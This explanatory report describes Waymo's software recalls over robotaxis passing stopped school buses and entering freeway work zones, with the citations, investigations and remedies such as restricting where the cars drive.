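The school-bus case began with an update made for another purpose. American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the company's cars had long had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting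 for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The effect resembles forgetting, although Waymo doesn't attribute it to training in the filing.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. By then, it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the cars now drove better around school buses than human drivers did.

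The violations continued. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had video of one from 1 December. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour session with two of its cars. *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, in School Transportation News, quotes a district official as saying there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. Waymo told The Independent that it was reviewing what it had learned from the session and had seen material improvement. It is not publicly known whether Waymo trained any network on these data, so the later violations can't count as a failure of retraining. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the district issued Waymo 25 tickets between August and early March.

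At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus, and its system sent a remote worker a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Many safety schemes recommend referring hard questions to a person, as happened here, but the person's answer was wrong. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. To judge Waymo's comparison with human drivers, one would need to know how many buses its cars met as well as how many tickets they got.

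In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays and not every violation leads to a citation.

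The second recall concerned closed work zones on freeways. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones six times. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. According to the filing, the cars had failed to recognise the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) counts at least 13 entries in total.

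The April measures dealt with closures as they appeared in Phoenix, and within weeks the same kind of failure returned in another form. Waymo stopped freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software is meant to recognise work zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow the car when it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Slowing the car and getting remote help could limit the harm even when the software recognises a work zone late or with low confidence. Cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June, four days before the last of them received the update.

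Restricting where the cars go was the quickest remedy both times. Waymo also did this after cars drove into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, its interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on driving and update the maps. Such limits keep the cars away from inputs they handle badly, if someone can predict where those inputs will occur. While the limits last, the cars also collect fewer examples of the conditions they most need to learn.
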